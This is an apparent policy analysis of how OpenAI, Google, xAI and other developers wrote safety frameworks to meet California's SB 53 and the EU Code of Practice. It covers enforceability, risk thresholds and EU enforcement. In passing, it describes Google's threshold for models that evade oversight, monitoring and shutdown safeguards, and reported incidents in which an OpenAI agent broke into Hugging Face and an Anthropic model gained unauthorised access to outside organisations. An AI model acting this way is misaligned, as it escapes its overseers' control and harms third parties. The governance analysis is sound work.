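The FGF is more detailed in a few areas. It sets out how OpenAI detects, classifies and investigates AI safety incidents and when it reports them to authorities, which fills the gap in the PF. It describes encryption, access limits and monitoring for unreleased model weights, even if the model has not reached a threshold. It also adds a process for updating reports on released models and a duty, which SB 53 already imposes, to publish reasons for material changes to the FGF within 30 days.

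### Whether the PF is still enforceable

OpenAI writes in the FGF's introduction that the PF and FGF "together describe" its practices. If this makes the PF part of OpenAI's legal framework, California can enforce the PF's more specific commitments. If not, OpenAI can break those commitments without violating its SB 53 framework.

The rest of the introduction suggests that the PF is not included. OpenAI names only the FGF as its framework under SB 53. It presents the PF as its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, and notes that the PF may define catastrophic risk differently. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the FGF applies "relevant parts" of the PF to its legal obligations, which implies that it deliberately left out the other parts.

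The Attorney General could argue that a document's function matters more than its name. OpenAI says the FGF sets out its protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, wording that closely follows SB 53's definition of a framework. The PF sets out protocols for the same purpose. If OpenAI needs both documents to describe its practices, the FGF alone is arguably incomplete.

The FGF also relies on the PF to describe governance. It gives a role to the Safety Advisory Group without explaining what the group is, and refers readers to Appendix B of the PF for more detail on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. Because SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal governance, the case for treating the PF as part of the legal framework is strongest for that appendix. OpenAI could reply that it cited the appendix as background and did not promise to comply with it. Even if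 a court rejected that argument, its ruling might not cover the PF's thresholds and most of its safeguards, which are in other sections.

If OpenAI gave thousands of employees access to a model with High cyber capability and no protection against misalignment, it would violate the PF. Under the FGF, the Attorney General would have to show that the deployment was one of the "cases" of internal use that the FGF covers but does not specify, and that OpenAI had failed to follow its own process for judging the risk. If OpenAI released the same model to the public with no safeguards, the FGF's general deployment rule would make the Attorney General's case much easier.

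SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements might still cover some breaches of the PF. "Together describe" is a claim about what OpenAI does now, so it could be misleading if the company routinely ignored the PF. But the Attorney General would have to show that the claim was materially misleading, and OpenAI could rely on the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. A single departure from the PF would probably not be enough.

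The PF is probably not enforceable as an SB 53 framework after 28 May, with Appendix B as a possible exception. It probably was enforceable before then, because OpenAI had no other known framework. If so, OpenAI reduced what California could enforce without changing the PF. The commitments that the FGF leaves out include the rule on protection against misalignment, which was central to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

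### Later versions of the two documents

OpenAI does not appear to have revised the FGF since May. ConductAtlas (2026), which automatically tracks changes to company web pages, recorded only formatting changes when OpenAI modified its page about the FGF in September. This is weak evidence, because the tracker covers the web page but not the PDF that contains the framework.

The PF is due for larger changes. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds with much of their content dating from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also links the rewrite to Astra's cyber capabilities.

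Meanwhile, OpenAI continued to apply version 2 of the PF. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical under the PF. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to the same threshold on 18 August. When OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September, it linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the PF before any of its models became Critical, but it does not appear to have published a new version by then.

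On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for models in research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models are trained without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research workloads, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. It is unclear whether these measures replace any part of the PF, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 of the framework.

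If OpenAI revises the PF, the FGF's tiers will not change automatically, because OpenAI copied the PF's definitions into the FGF instead of referring to them. OpenAI could redefine High and Critical in the PF while the FGF's Tiers 2 and 3 kept the April 2025 wording. If the PF is no longer part of its legal framework, OpenAI could also rewrite it without having to justify the change under California law.

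## 2026: Google and other large developers, and the dispute over separate legal documents

Google amended its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) and kept the title, rather than writing a second document for the new laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 3.0 to 22 September 2025, one week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), followed on 17 April 2026, about three and a half months after SB 53 took effect and about as long before the Commission could enforce the EU duties. The timing therefore doesn't suggest which law, if either, prompted the revision.

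### Google's framework on 1 January 2026

Google does not appear to have announced which document served as its SB 53 framework when the law took effect. FSF 3.0 is the most likely candidate, because it was the only Google policy in METR's December 2025 survey.

Version 3.1 doesn't settle the question. Google doesn't declare compliance with SB 53 or the EU AI Act in it, or use the term "catastrophic risk". It mentions the California law only in a footnote of background reading, which links to Anthropic's announcement of the FCF, Anthropic's separate legal framework. But Google calls the FSF a set of protocols for addressing severe risks from frontier models, which is close to SB 53's definition of a framework.

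*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, treats the FSF as the document through which Google meets its legal duties. It says the new version makes it easier to see how Google "operationalizes some of its regulatory obligations". It also notes that the text now refers to "Google", where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". This change would suit a document with a legal role, because the duty falls on the company rather than its research division, but Google has not explained it.

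Google has good reason to accept this reading. If the FSF were not its legal framework and SB 53 covered the company on 1 January, Google would apparently have had no published framework.

If FSF 3.0 was the legal framework, version 3.1 was probably a material modification, and Google had until 17 May to publish a justification. Only one of the six items in the new version's changelog states a purpose, which is better security against insiders and non-state attackers. Google explains a second item, the new lower thresholds, elsewhere in the text. It doesn't explain why it merged two risk categories, and the GovAI researcher could only presume that the two involve similar threats and safeguards. Version 3.1 was the first to appear without a press release. Since SB 53 sets no standard for a justification, a short changelog may be enough.

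### Thresholds: a lower tier and a merged category

Google built the FSF around *Critical Capability Levels* (CCLs), its capability thresholds for severe harm. The CCL for CBRN weapons has the same wording as the one METR quoted from version 3.0. A model reaches this level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

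The main addition is a lower tier, *Tracked Capability Levels* (TCLs), for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google set one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to escape oversight.

Under SB 53, a model that would help a small group kill 60 people in a chemical attack poses a catastrophic risk, but a company that reserved "severe" for thousands of deaths would have no threshold for it. OpenAI's tiers have this gap. Google's CBRN TCL might now cover such a model, but Google gives no number for either "significant" or "severe", and the GovAI review criticises it for not explaining the distinction. Google also has no TCL for cyberattacks, so a model that could cause $2 billion in damage on its own would have to reach the CCL before the FSF required a response.

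The other TCL is Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches this level if it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The GovAI researcher says this is arguably the most important TCL to get right, but objects that its definition is vague and names no tests.

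In version 3.0, Google put misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend) in a separate category labelled exploratory. Version 3.1 combines it with the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. Google has made a real improvement by defining a process for misalignment, which includes deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

But the combined category is lopsided. Its lower tier measures stealth, while its two critical levels measure only research ability:

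- *Acceleration* applies once people have used the model to speed up AI development and overall progress has become substantially faster than in the past.
- *Automation* applies if the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

A model that was extremely good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at AI research would therefore never rise above the TCL. Only a CCL triggers a *safety case*, a structured argument that Google has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, so this model would not trigger one. OpenAI's legal framework has the opposite gap, because a model that automated research without being deceptive would have no clear place in its loss-of-control tiers.

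### Triggered actions and the room for discretion

Google now organises its risk management in five steps. It identifies the risks a model might pose, tests what the model could do without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the risk that remains and decides whether that risk is acceptable. According to the GovAI review, many of these elements already existed in earlier versions of its framework, so the new structure mostly makes them easier to follow.

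Google has added criteria for when to retest an updated model. After each round of further training, staff check whether the model has gained meaningful new abilities or improved materially. Google does a full assessment only if staff find such a change and Google believes it could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google may skip the full assessment for small releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold.

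Version 3.1 also raises the recommended security for models that reach a misuse CCL from Security Level 2, on RAND's scale for protecting model weights, to a new "Security Level 2+". The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Possible measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a 24-hour response team.

Google explains why it stopped there. For CBRN weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a stolen model are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced state actors might want the model, but expects automated defence to limit the damage and considers the cost of stronger security unjustified. The first argument is incomplete, because a more capable thief could steal the weights and leak them to everyone else. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging.

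The FSF recommends Security Level 2+ but does not require it, so the GovAI researcher overstates the policy in writing that Google "commits to" the higher standard. Google may accept weaker security for a model if it judges the protection adequate for another reason, such as that it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If a competitor stored an equally dangerous model at Level 2, Google could do the same without violating the FSF.

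Google can make a similar comparison when it decides whether to release a model. If another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google may count this as evidence that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company respond to careless competitors, but only under conditions that Google did not set for itself, such as acknowledging the change publicly.

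Google also has discretion over the process as a whole, which it conducts "as appropriate". It may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards. "The appropriate governance function" makes the decisions, but Google doesn't name it, even in its new governance section.

By the five-part test, Google added two thresholds, tied an assessment and a release decision to each, and recommended stronger security for dangerous models. These changes were substantive, unlike most of xAI's in December. But Google did not identify who decides, and it kept enough discretion that the Attorney General would find it hard to prove a violation unless Google skipped a step entirely, for example by not writing a safety case before releasing a model that had reached a CCL.

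### What the laws required of Google

The changes that did most to strengthen the FSF were mostly ones that the laws did not demand.

| Change in version 3.1 | Nearest legal requirement | Did the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Levels | SB 53: describe thresholds, which "may include" several tiers. Code of Practice: measurable tiers | No. Lower tiers are optional in California, and Google gives no measure for its own |
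| Security Level 2+ | SB 53: describe how the company secures unreleased weights | Not in California, which sets no level |
| Five-step process | SB 53: describe assessment, mitigation and review. Code: proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The content in part, but not the structure |
| Check on updated models | SB 53: explain when a modified model needs fresh disclosures | Largely, although Google's check leads to new tests and not directly to a new report |
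| Merger of misalignment with AI research | Code: cover loss of control | No. Google could have kept the categories separate |
| Governance section | Both laws: describe internal responsibilities | Yes |

Google wrote very little on some topics that SB 53 does require. It mentions incidents only to say that it tries to learn from them after releasing a model, and doesn't explain how it would identify a critical safety incident. It involves outside experts "as needed", without saying when, or what information they would receive. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to inform the authorities, whereas SB 53 requires reports of critical incidents by a deadline.

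Google promises to review the FSF every year, as SB 53 requires, and sooner if it has reason to think the FSF is inadequate or that staff are not following it. Each review covers both whether the FSF is still suitable and whether Google has complied with it. The compliance check goes beyond SB 53 and is close to what the EU's Code requires.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published voluntary policies before SB 53 took effect. All three easily exceed its revenue threshold of $500 million, but it is less certain whether each had begun training a model above the computing threshold by 1 January. The table lists the largest developers' main documents and the text each one followed.

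| Document | Date | Predecessor | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 | Version 1.0 | Revised its voluntary policy before SB 53 passed |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 2025 | None | Published a voluntary policy |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | By December 2025 | None | Published a voluntary policy |
| Google, FSF 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | FSF 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Revised its voluntary policy |
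| Anthropic, FCF | 19 December 2025 | RSP 2.2, which stayed in force | Wrote a new document |
| xAI, FAIF | 30 December 2025 | RMF, 20 August 2025 | Renamed its policy and made small additions |
| Google, FSF 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | FSF 3.0 | Amended its policy under the same name |
| OpenAI, FGF | 28 May 2026 | PF version 2, 15 April 2025, which stayed in force | Wrote a new document and copied the main thresholds |
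| xAI, revised FAIF | 30 June 2026 | FAIF of December 2025 | Rewrote its policy |

The year given for Microsoft's policy comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which counts Microsoft's and Meta's policies among the most established. Microsoft's policy has the same title as OpenAI's FGF, but their purposes are unrelated, since Microsoft wrote its policy before SB 53 became law.

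METR's December 2025 survey shows which policies these companies could have relied on at the start of January 2026, but not which document each company named as its legal framework or what it changed that year. The survey quotes enough of the policies to show how well each would have met California's requirements without changes.

Meta's policy covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It has no category for radiological or nuclear weapons or for a model that evades control, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these. Its thresholds also depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, this wording excludes a model that offers only the same help as one already available.

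Yet Meta also made an unusually firm promise that it "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. If Meta named this policy as its SB 53 framework, California could enforce that promise. OpenAI's FGF contains no requirement to halt, and Anthropic's announcement of the FCF mentions none. A company that reuses an old policy can therefore end up with a stricter legal duty than one that drafts a new text with the law in mind.

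Microsoft's policy fits the statute better. It covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and grades each ability from low to critical. For CBRN weapons, a model is "high" if it meaningfully helps someone with a scientific or technical education to develop and deliver a known threat, or helps an expert with a new one. It is "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. Microsoft deliberately keeps these thresholds qualitative because it says methods for assessing the risk are still immature.

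Amazon's policy covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but has no separate category for loss of control. Amazon's development teams apply "appropriate safeguards" when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so the policy does not require safeguards after an inconclusive test. By contrast, Anthropic's RSP 2.2 required safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was below the threshold. METR found conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's policy, but none for halting development.

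NVIDIA would have had more to add to its policy, because METR found no capability thresholds in it and SB 53 requires covered companies to describe how they set them. NVIDIA's revenue is far above the law's minimum, so whether the requirement applies would depend on whether NVIDIA trains a large enough model of its own.

### The case for two documents and the case for one

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their separate documents on similar grounds. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) reserves the RSP for the company's view of best practice, which might go beyond or differ from the law. OpenAI calls the PF "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and says the FGF applies the relevant parts of that approach to legal requirements.

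There are two practical reasons for separate documents. First, companies and legislators may reasonably worry about different harms. Anthropic's RSP now concentrates on threats to civilisation, whereas SB 53 starts just above 50 casualties, so a single document for both purposes would need two definitions of catastrophe. Second, a company that is unsure whether it can meet an ambitious goal has less reason to publish it if failure could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

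The GovAI review disagrees, saying that the separation was not necessary. It "tentatively" welcomes that Google does not appear to have followed Anthropic and OpenAI. The review refers to an earlier GovAI post for the argument, but other evidence supports the conclusion. Neither law requires a second document, and METR's example framework covers both laws in one text. Google's FSF likewise covers automated AI research and large-scale manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention.

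A single document can also contain goals that the company does not promise to meet. Google recommends Security Level 4 for a model that could automate its research teams, but emphasises that the whole industry would have to adopt it. Anthropic also separates goals from commitments within its RSP. A company worried about penalties could therefore label its goals as recommendations and publish them in the same document as its binding commitments.

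The underlying dispute is whether a company should be liable for promises that the law did not require it to make. A company with two documents can make a firm promise ("we will") that the Attorney General cannot enforce. If it has only one, it must either accept liability for that promise or publicly weaken the wording. A single document is more informative for readers, who would otherwise have to work out how the documents relate, as with OpenAI's claim that the PF and FGF "together describe" its practices. But it may also lead companies to make fewer firm promises.

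### Does a separate legal text shrink to the minimum?

OpenAI provides the clearest evidence that it can. In the FGF's introduction, OpenAI writes that it designed the document "to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It copied the PF's thresholds for biological and cyber risks into the FGF almost exactly, but left out most of the safeguards that those thresholds trigger.

Such omissions also make the law less useful. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to check their claims. If a company's legal framework contains only the baseline, officials learn less from it about what the company does and have fewer specific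 claims to check.

After the cuts that Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic's voluntary policy, the RSP, leaves out cyber, radiological and nuclear risks that its FCF covers. The legal minimum can therefore be higher than what a company would choose for itself, and a separate legal document can keep that minimum in place while the voluntary policy changes.

### Does a single text make lawyers weaken the policy?

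After January 2026, Google kept the FSF's CBRN threshold, added a lower one and raised its recommended level of security. This suggests that legal exposure doesn't reliably weaken a combined document. The FSF's frequent use of "as appropriate" is weak evidence that lawyers softened it, because Stelling and colleagues found the same phrase throughout the industry's policies in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Google's case is still only a partial test, because the FSF already left the company so much discretion that its lawyers may have seen little legal risk in it.

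xAI's single document fits the worry better. Six months after SB 53 made its numerical limits enforceable, xAI removed them all. But it had also weakened commitments in August 2025, when its policy was purely voluntary, and the June rewrite borrowed heavily from the EU's Code. Since xAI gave no reasons, fear of a penalty is only one possible explanation.

Keeping the RSP separate from Anthropic's legal framework did not protect it either. The two were already separate when Anthropic dropped the RSP's promise to pause, and none of the reasons the company gave depends on who can sue. OpenAI, the other company with two documents, has so far not changed the text of the PF, although it announced a rewrite in August.

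Four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and each had other reasons for what it did. Still, the evidence for the first risk is stronger. Comparing OpenAI's two texts reveals the omissions, but nobody has shown that a company weakened a combined document because of SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does, as METR explains in a guide to the new laws. It also gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI can add the extra detail to their legal documents without changing their voluntary policies. If Google is covered and keeps a single document, it will have to add that detail to the FSF, which is vaguest on incidents, outside experts and who makes the decisions.

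## August 2025 to late 2026: what the EU code added to the frameworks

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk largely leaves out harmful manipulation, but the EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess it as one of four named risks. If a company added manipulation to its framework after the Code appeared in July 2025, California's law is unlikely to be the reason. Manipulation is therefore a fairly clean test of whether a legal duty changed a framework's contents.

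METR's example framework, which follows the Code closely, describes the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. One example would be a model that held thousands of tailored conversations to turn voters against an election result.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under that chapter, a signatory searches for systemic risks that its model might pose, and must include the four specified risks even if it decides that its model doesn't pose them. It then analyses each risk, using evidence that ranges from tests of the model to monitoring after release.

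### Harmful manipulation, company by company

OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped persuasion from the PF's tracked categories in version 2, in April 2025, shortly before the Code appeared. The Future of Life Institute, comparing the 2025 policies with the Code, listed the three categories that remained: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in RSP 2.2, but made no commitment because, after consulting experts, it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood".

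| Document | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, PF version 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic acknowledges the risk and commits to nothing |
| xAI, RMF (August 2025) and FAIF (December 2025) | No category |
| Google, FSF 3.0 (September 2025) | A threshold marked exploratory |
| Anthropic, FCF (December 2025) | Absent from the risks in Anthropic's announcement |
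| Google, FSF 3.1 (April 2026) | The threshold stays, with a higher recommended level of security |
| OpenAI, FGF (May 2026) | A named risk with no tiers |
| xAI, revised FAIF (June 2026) | A named risk with no safeguards of its own |

The Code almost certainly explains why OpenAI returned to the subject of manipulation. OpenAI covers it in the FGF, which is also the public summary of its EU framework, but still doesn't track it in the PF. OpenAI's definition also begins with "the strategic distortion of human behavior", nearly the phrase in METR's text, and then gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

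The FGF contains little about manipulation beyond the definition. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but writes that its approach to manipulation is still in the early stages of development. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. The argument has some merit, since an influence operation may show up only as a pattern across many accounts, which a test of a single model would miss. But the Code requires both testing before release and monitoring after it. When the AI Office discussed monitoring with signatories on 17 July 2026, it said that information about real-world use could complement evaluations before deployment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

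One sentence in OpenAI's FGF seems to come from Google DeepMind's FSF 3.1, published six weeks earlier. Google DeepMind called its manipulation threshold exploratory, "subject to further research", and liable to change substantially over time. OpenAI used almost the same words to describe "this risk tier", although that section of the FGF contains no tier.

xAI left less room for doubt about the Code's influence, because it credited the Code in a footnote for the term "Harmful Manipulation Risks". Its definition, however, matches Google's word for word and not the Code's. xAI wrote a separate passage on how it addresses each of the other three risks and none on manipulation, and the filters it describes are for CBRN topics and cyberattacks. Its general process applies to every risk it identifies, so xAI has promised to assess manipulation without indicating which tests it would use or what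 result would worry it.

Only Google published a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add harm at severe scale. Google then has to develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, and it releases the model externally only after internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. It recommends Security Level 2+ for the weights and argues against stricter security because, it says, manipulation does its harm slowly and society can defend itself. Google doesn't identify the high-stakes contexts or name a test, so the threshold is far from measurable. But Google does connect a capability to an action, which OpenAI and xAI do not do for this risk.

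Google's reasons for adding the threshold are also the hardest to establish. Version 3.0 came out about ten weeks after the Code and seven weeks after the EU duties began to apply, so the Code could have prompted the addition. But Google attributes its choice of risks to "early research", as the Future of Life Institute noted, and version 3.1 neither cites the Code nor uses its definition. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google's condition for an early review of the FSF, "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" the document's adequacy or Google's compliance with it, closely follows the Code's wording. Google was therefore drafting with the Code in mind by April 2026. Only the timing suggests that the Code influenced the September 2025 addition, which Google may have planned anyway.

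It is unclear whether Anthropic's FCF covers manipulation. The risks listed in its announcement follow SB 53's definition and leave manipulation out, which suggests that Anthropic wrote it mainly for California. But Anthropic has also signed the Code, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* mentions, so it must give the AI Office a framework that covers manipulation. That material could be in a part of the FCF that the announcement didn't summarise, or in a separate document that only the AI Office can read.

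### Margins, exemptions and six-monthly checks

The frameworks also reflect some of the Code's procedural rules, which may then apply outside the EU. OpenAI's FGF is both its SB 53 framework and its EU summary, so if OpenAI adopts a rule from the Code there without limiting it to the EU, California's Attorney General may be able to enforce it too.

**Safety margins.** A safety margin is an allowance for error in testing. If a company thinks a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, a margin of 10 means that it acts at 50. Before accepting the risk that remains after safeguards, OpenAI reviews its tiers and incorporates "appropriate safety margins", but it doesn't say how large they are. The clause isn't limited to the EU, so OpenAI must comply with it in California. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI applied no margin, or one that nobody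 could call appropriate.

xAI's June framework contains the same sentence about margins, and the one before it, word for word. OpenAI had published them 33 days earlier. This probably explains why xAI refers to "risk tiers" that it never defines: the sentence made sense in the FGF, where the tiers follow a page later. The two companies might have worked from a common source, but direct copying is the simpler explanation. Either way, some of the language that xAI took on for the EU seems to have reached it through competitors' documents. Like OpenAI, xAI doesn't confine the clause to Europe.

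Google's version is more concrete. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to keep a model from passing a critical level unnoticed between assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. Google may also move a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Google doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how wide the buffer is. This passage isn't limited to the EU either.

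**"Similarly safe or safer" models.** Under the Code, a model that is no riskier than one already judged acceptable qualifies for lighter treatment. In METR's version, for example, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators the usual access to such a model. OpenAI uses the rule only as an exception to its duty to update reports, so the rule doesn't by itself bind OpenAI to anything. OpenAI cites the Code's Appendix 2.2 for the phrase's meaning. Neither Google nor xAI uses the phrase. Google's comparison with rival models differs from the Code's rule because a competitor's model with few safeguards can count in favour of a release even if nobody has judged that model acceptable.

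**The six-monthly check.** METR's November draft, which follows the Code here, has the developer repeat its full risk assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. OpenAI's promise is weaker. It will "determine whether to update" the report on its most capable models once every six months, which could mean a short internal discussion. The exceptions also differ:

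| METR's example: no new assessment if | FGF: no update if |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | The model's capabilities have not *materially* changed |
| The developer will release a more capable model within a month | OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month |
| The model counts as similarly safe or safer for each identified risk | The model counts as similarly safe or safer |

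Propensities are what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users, and affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as controlling a web browser. If OpenAI gave an existing model access to a company's payment system, the model would be no more capable than before, so the FGF's first exception would apply, though METR's would not. OpenAI closes part of this gap elsewhere by promising an update if a new use or integration gives it reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

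That second promise applies only to models "subject to the EU AI Act". It is unclear whether the six-monthly check has the same limit. The check appears in the next paragraph, begins with "in any event" and covers OpenAI's "most capable frontier models" without mentioning Europe, but it is under the same heading and relies on the Code for one of its exceptions. The more natural reading is that OpenAI meant it for the EU. The Attorney General could answer that OpenAI treats the model report and California's transparency report as the same document, and that a reader in California would read the promise literally. SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model, so on the Attorney General's reading OpenAI would have accepted a duty beyond what the law requires.

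xAI promises a full assessment once a year, half as often as METR's example requires for the most capable models, and doesn't limit it to the EU.

Small differences in wording can affect whether OpenAI's commitments under the EU Code also apply in California. OpenAI commits to keeping the FGF "state-of-the-art", the Code's standard, which METR quotes as going "beyond best practice". SB 53 has no such standard, but OpenAI made the commitment for the whole document, so it plausibly applies in California too. But OpenAI's promise to write a remediation plan when it finds it has broken the framework begins "For the EU Code of Practice". A breach in California would still violate SB 53, but the FGF doesn't commit OpenAI to a plan for correcting it.

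All three public texts omit some of the Code's most demanding requirements. In the full framework, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached, and must state their assumptions. None of the public texts includes these estimates. They would tell the public a good deal about what a company expects of its own models, but if they exist, only the AI Office has them.

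### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. It used the time to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office received information from providers and worked with them to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. Google, OpenAI and xAI all revised or replaced a framework in the last four months of that period. AI Office staff may therefore have privately influenced the wording, though none of the three documents describes such an exchange.

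Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's availability on the market (Borak, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, 2026). That power probably matters more to a large developer than a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, because the company could lose its European sales of a new model.

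The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

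There were two sets. One, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The other covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set, but Mondaq says Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

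Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which a safety framework helps a company satisfy. These questions were the AI Office's first formal opportunity to test a reused framework against the law. Neither the questions nor the answers are public. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed two incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is the closest the Commission is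 reported to have come to judging company texts. But the account is second-hand and doesn't identify the documents, which may have been incident reports rather than frameworks.

Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase. The official said the rules do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico).

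Samwald and colleagues wrote the Code to cover a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. The risk process in OpenAI's legal framework, the FGF, covers internal use only "in some cases". If the Commission's view prevails, the FGF's stated scope could be narrower than the duty it summarises, unless the unpublished EU framework goes further.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a less established source,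 reports that each company had received two requests, that the replies arrived on 24 November, and that the Commission wants to know how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the summer. The Commission had imposed no sanction.

The Commission has therefore not publicly judged any reused framework adequate or inadequate, but its silence does not mean approval. The AI Office should already have each signatory's full framework and could object to one at any time, because under the Code's stated objectives, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act.

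## Governance sections and whistleblower references in the 2025 and 2026 documents

SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten topics, one of which is the internal governance that ensures the company carries out the rest. The whistleblower rules are in a separate part of the act, Section 4, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These rules bind a company whether or not its framework mentions them, so a framework can omit whistleblowers and still comply with the law.

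### What the whistleblower rules require

The rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size must not stop these employees from disclosing that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. It must not retaliate against them for such disclosures, and it must tell employees about their rights. An employee can sue for an injunction and also seek any remedies available under existing law.

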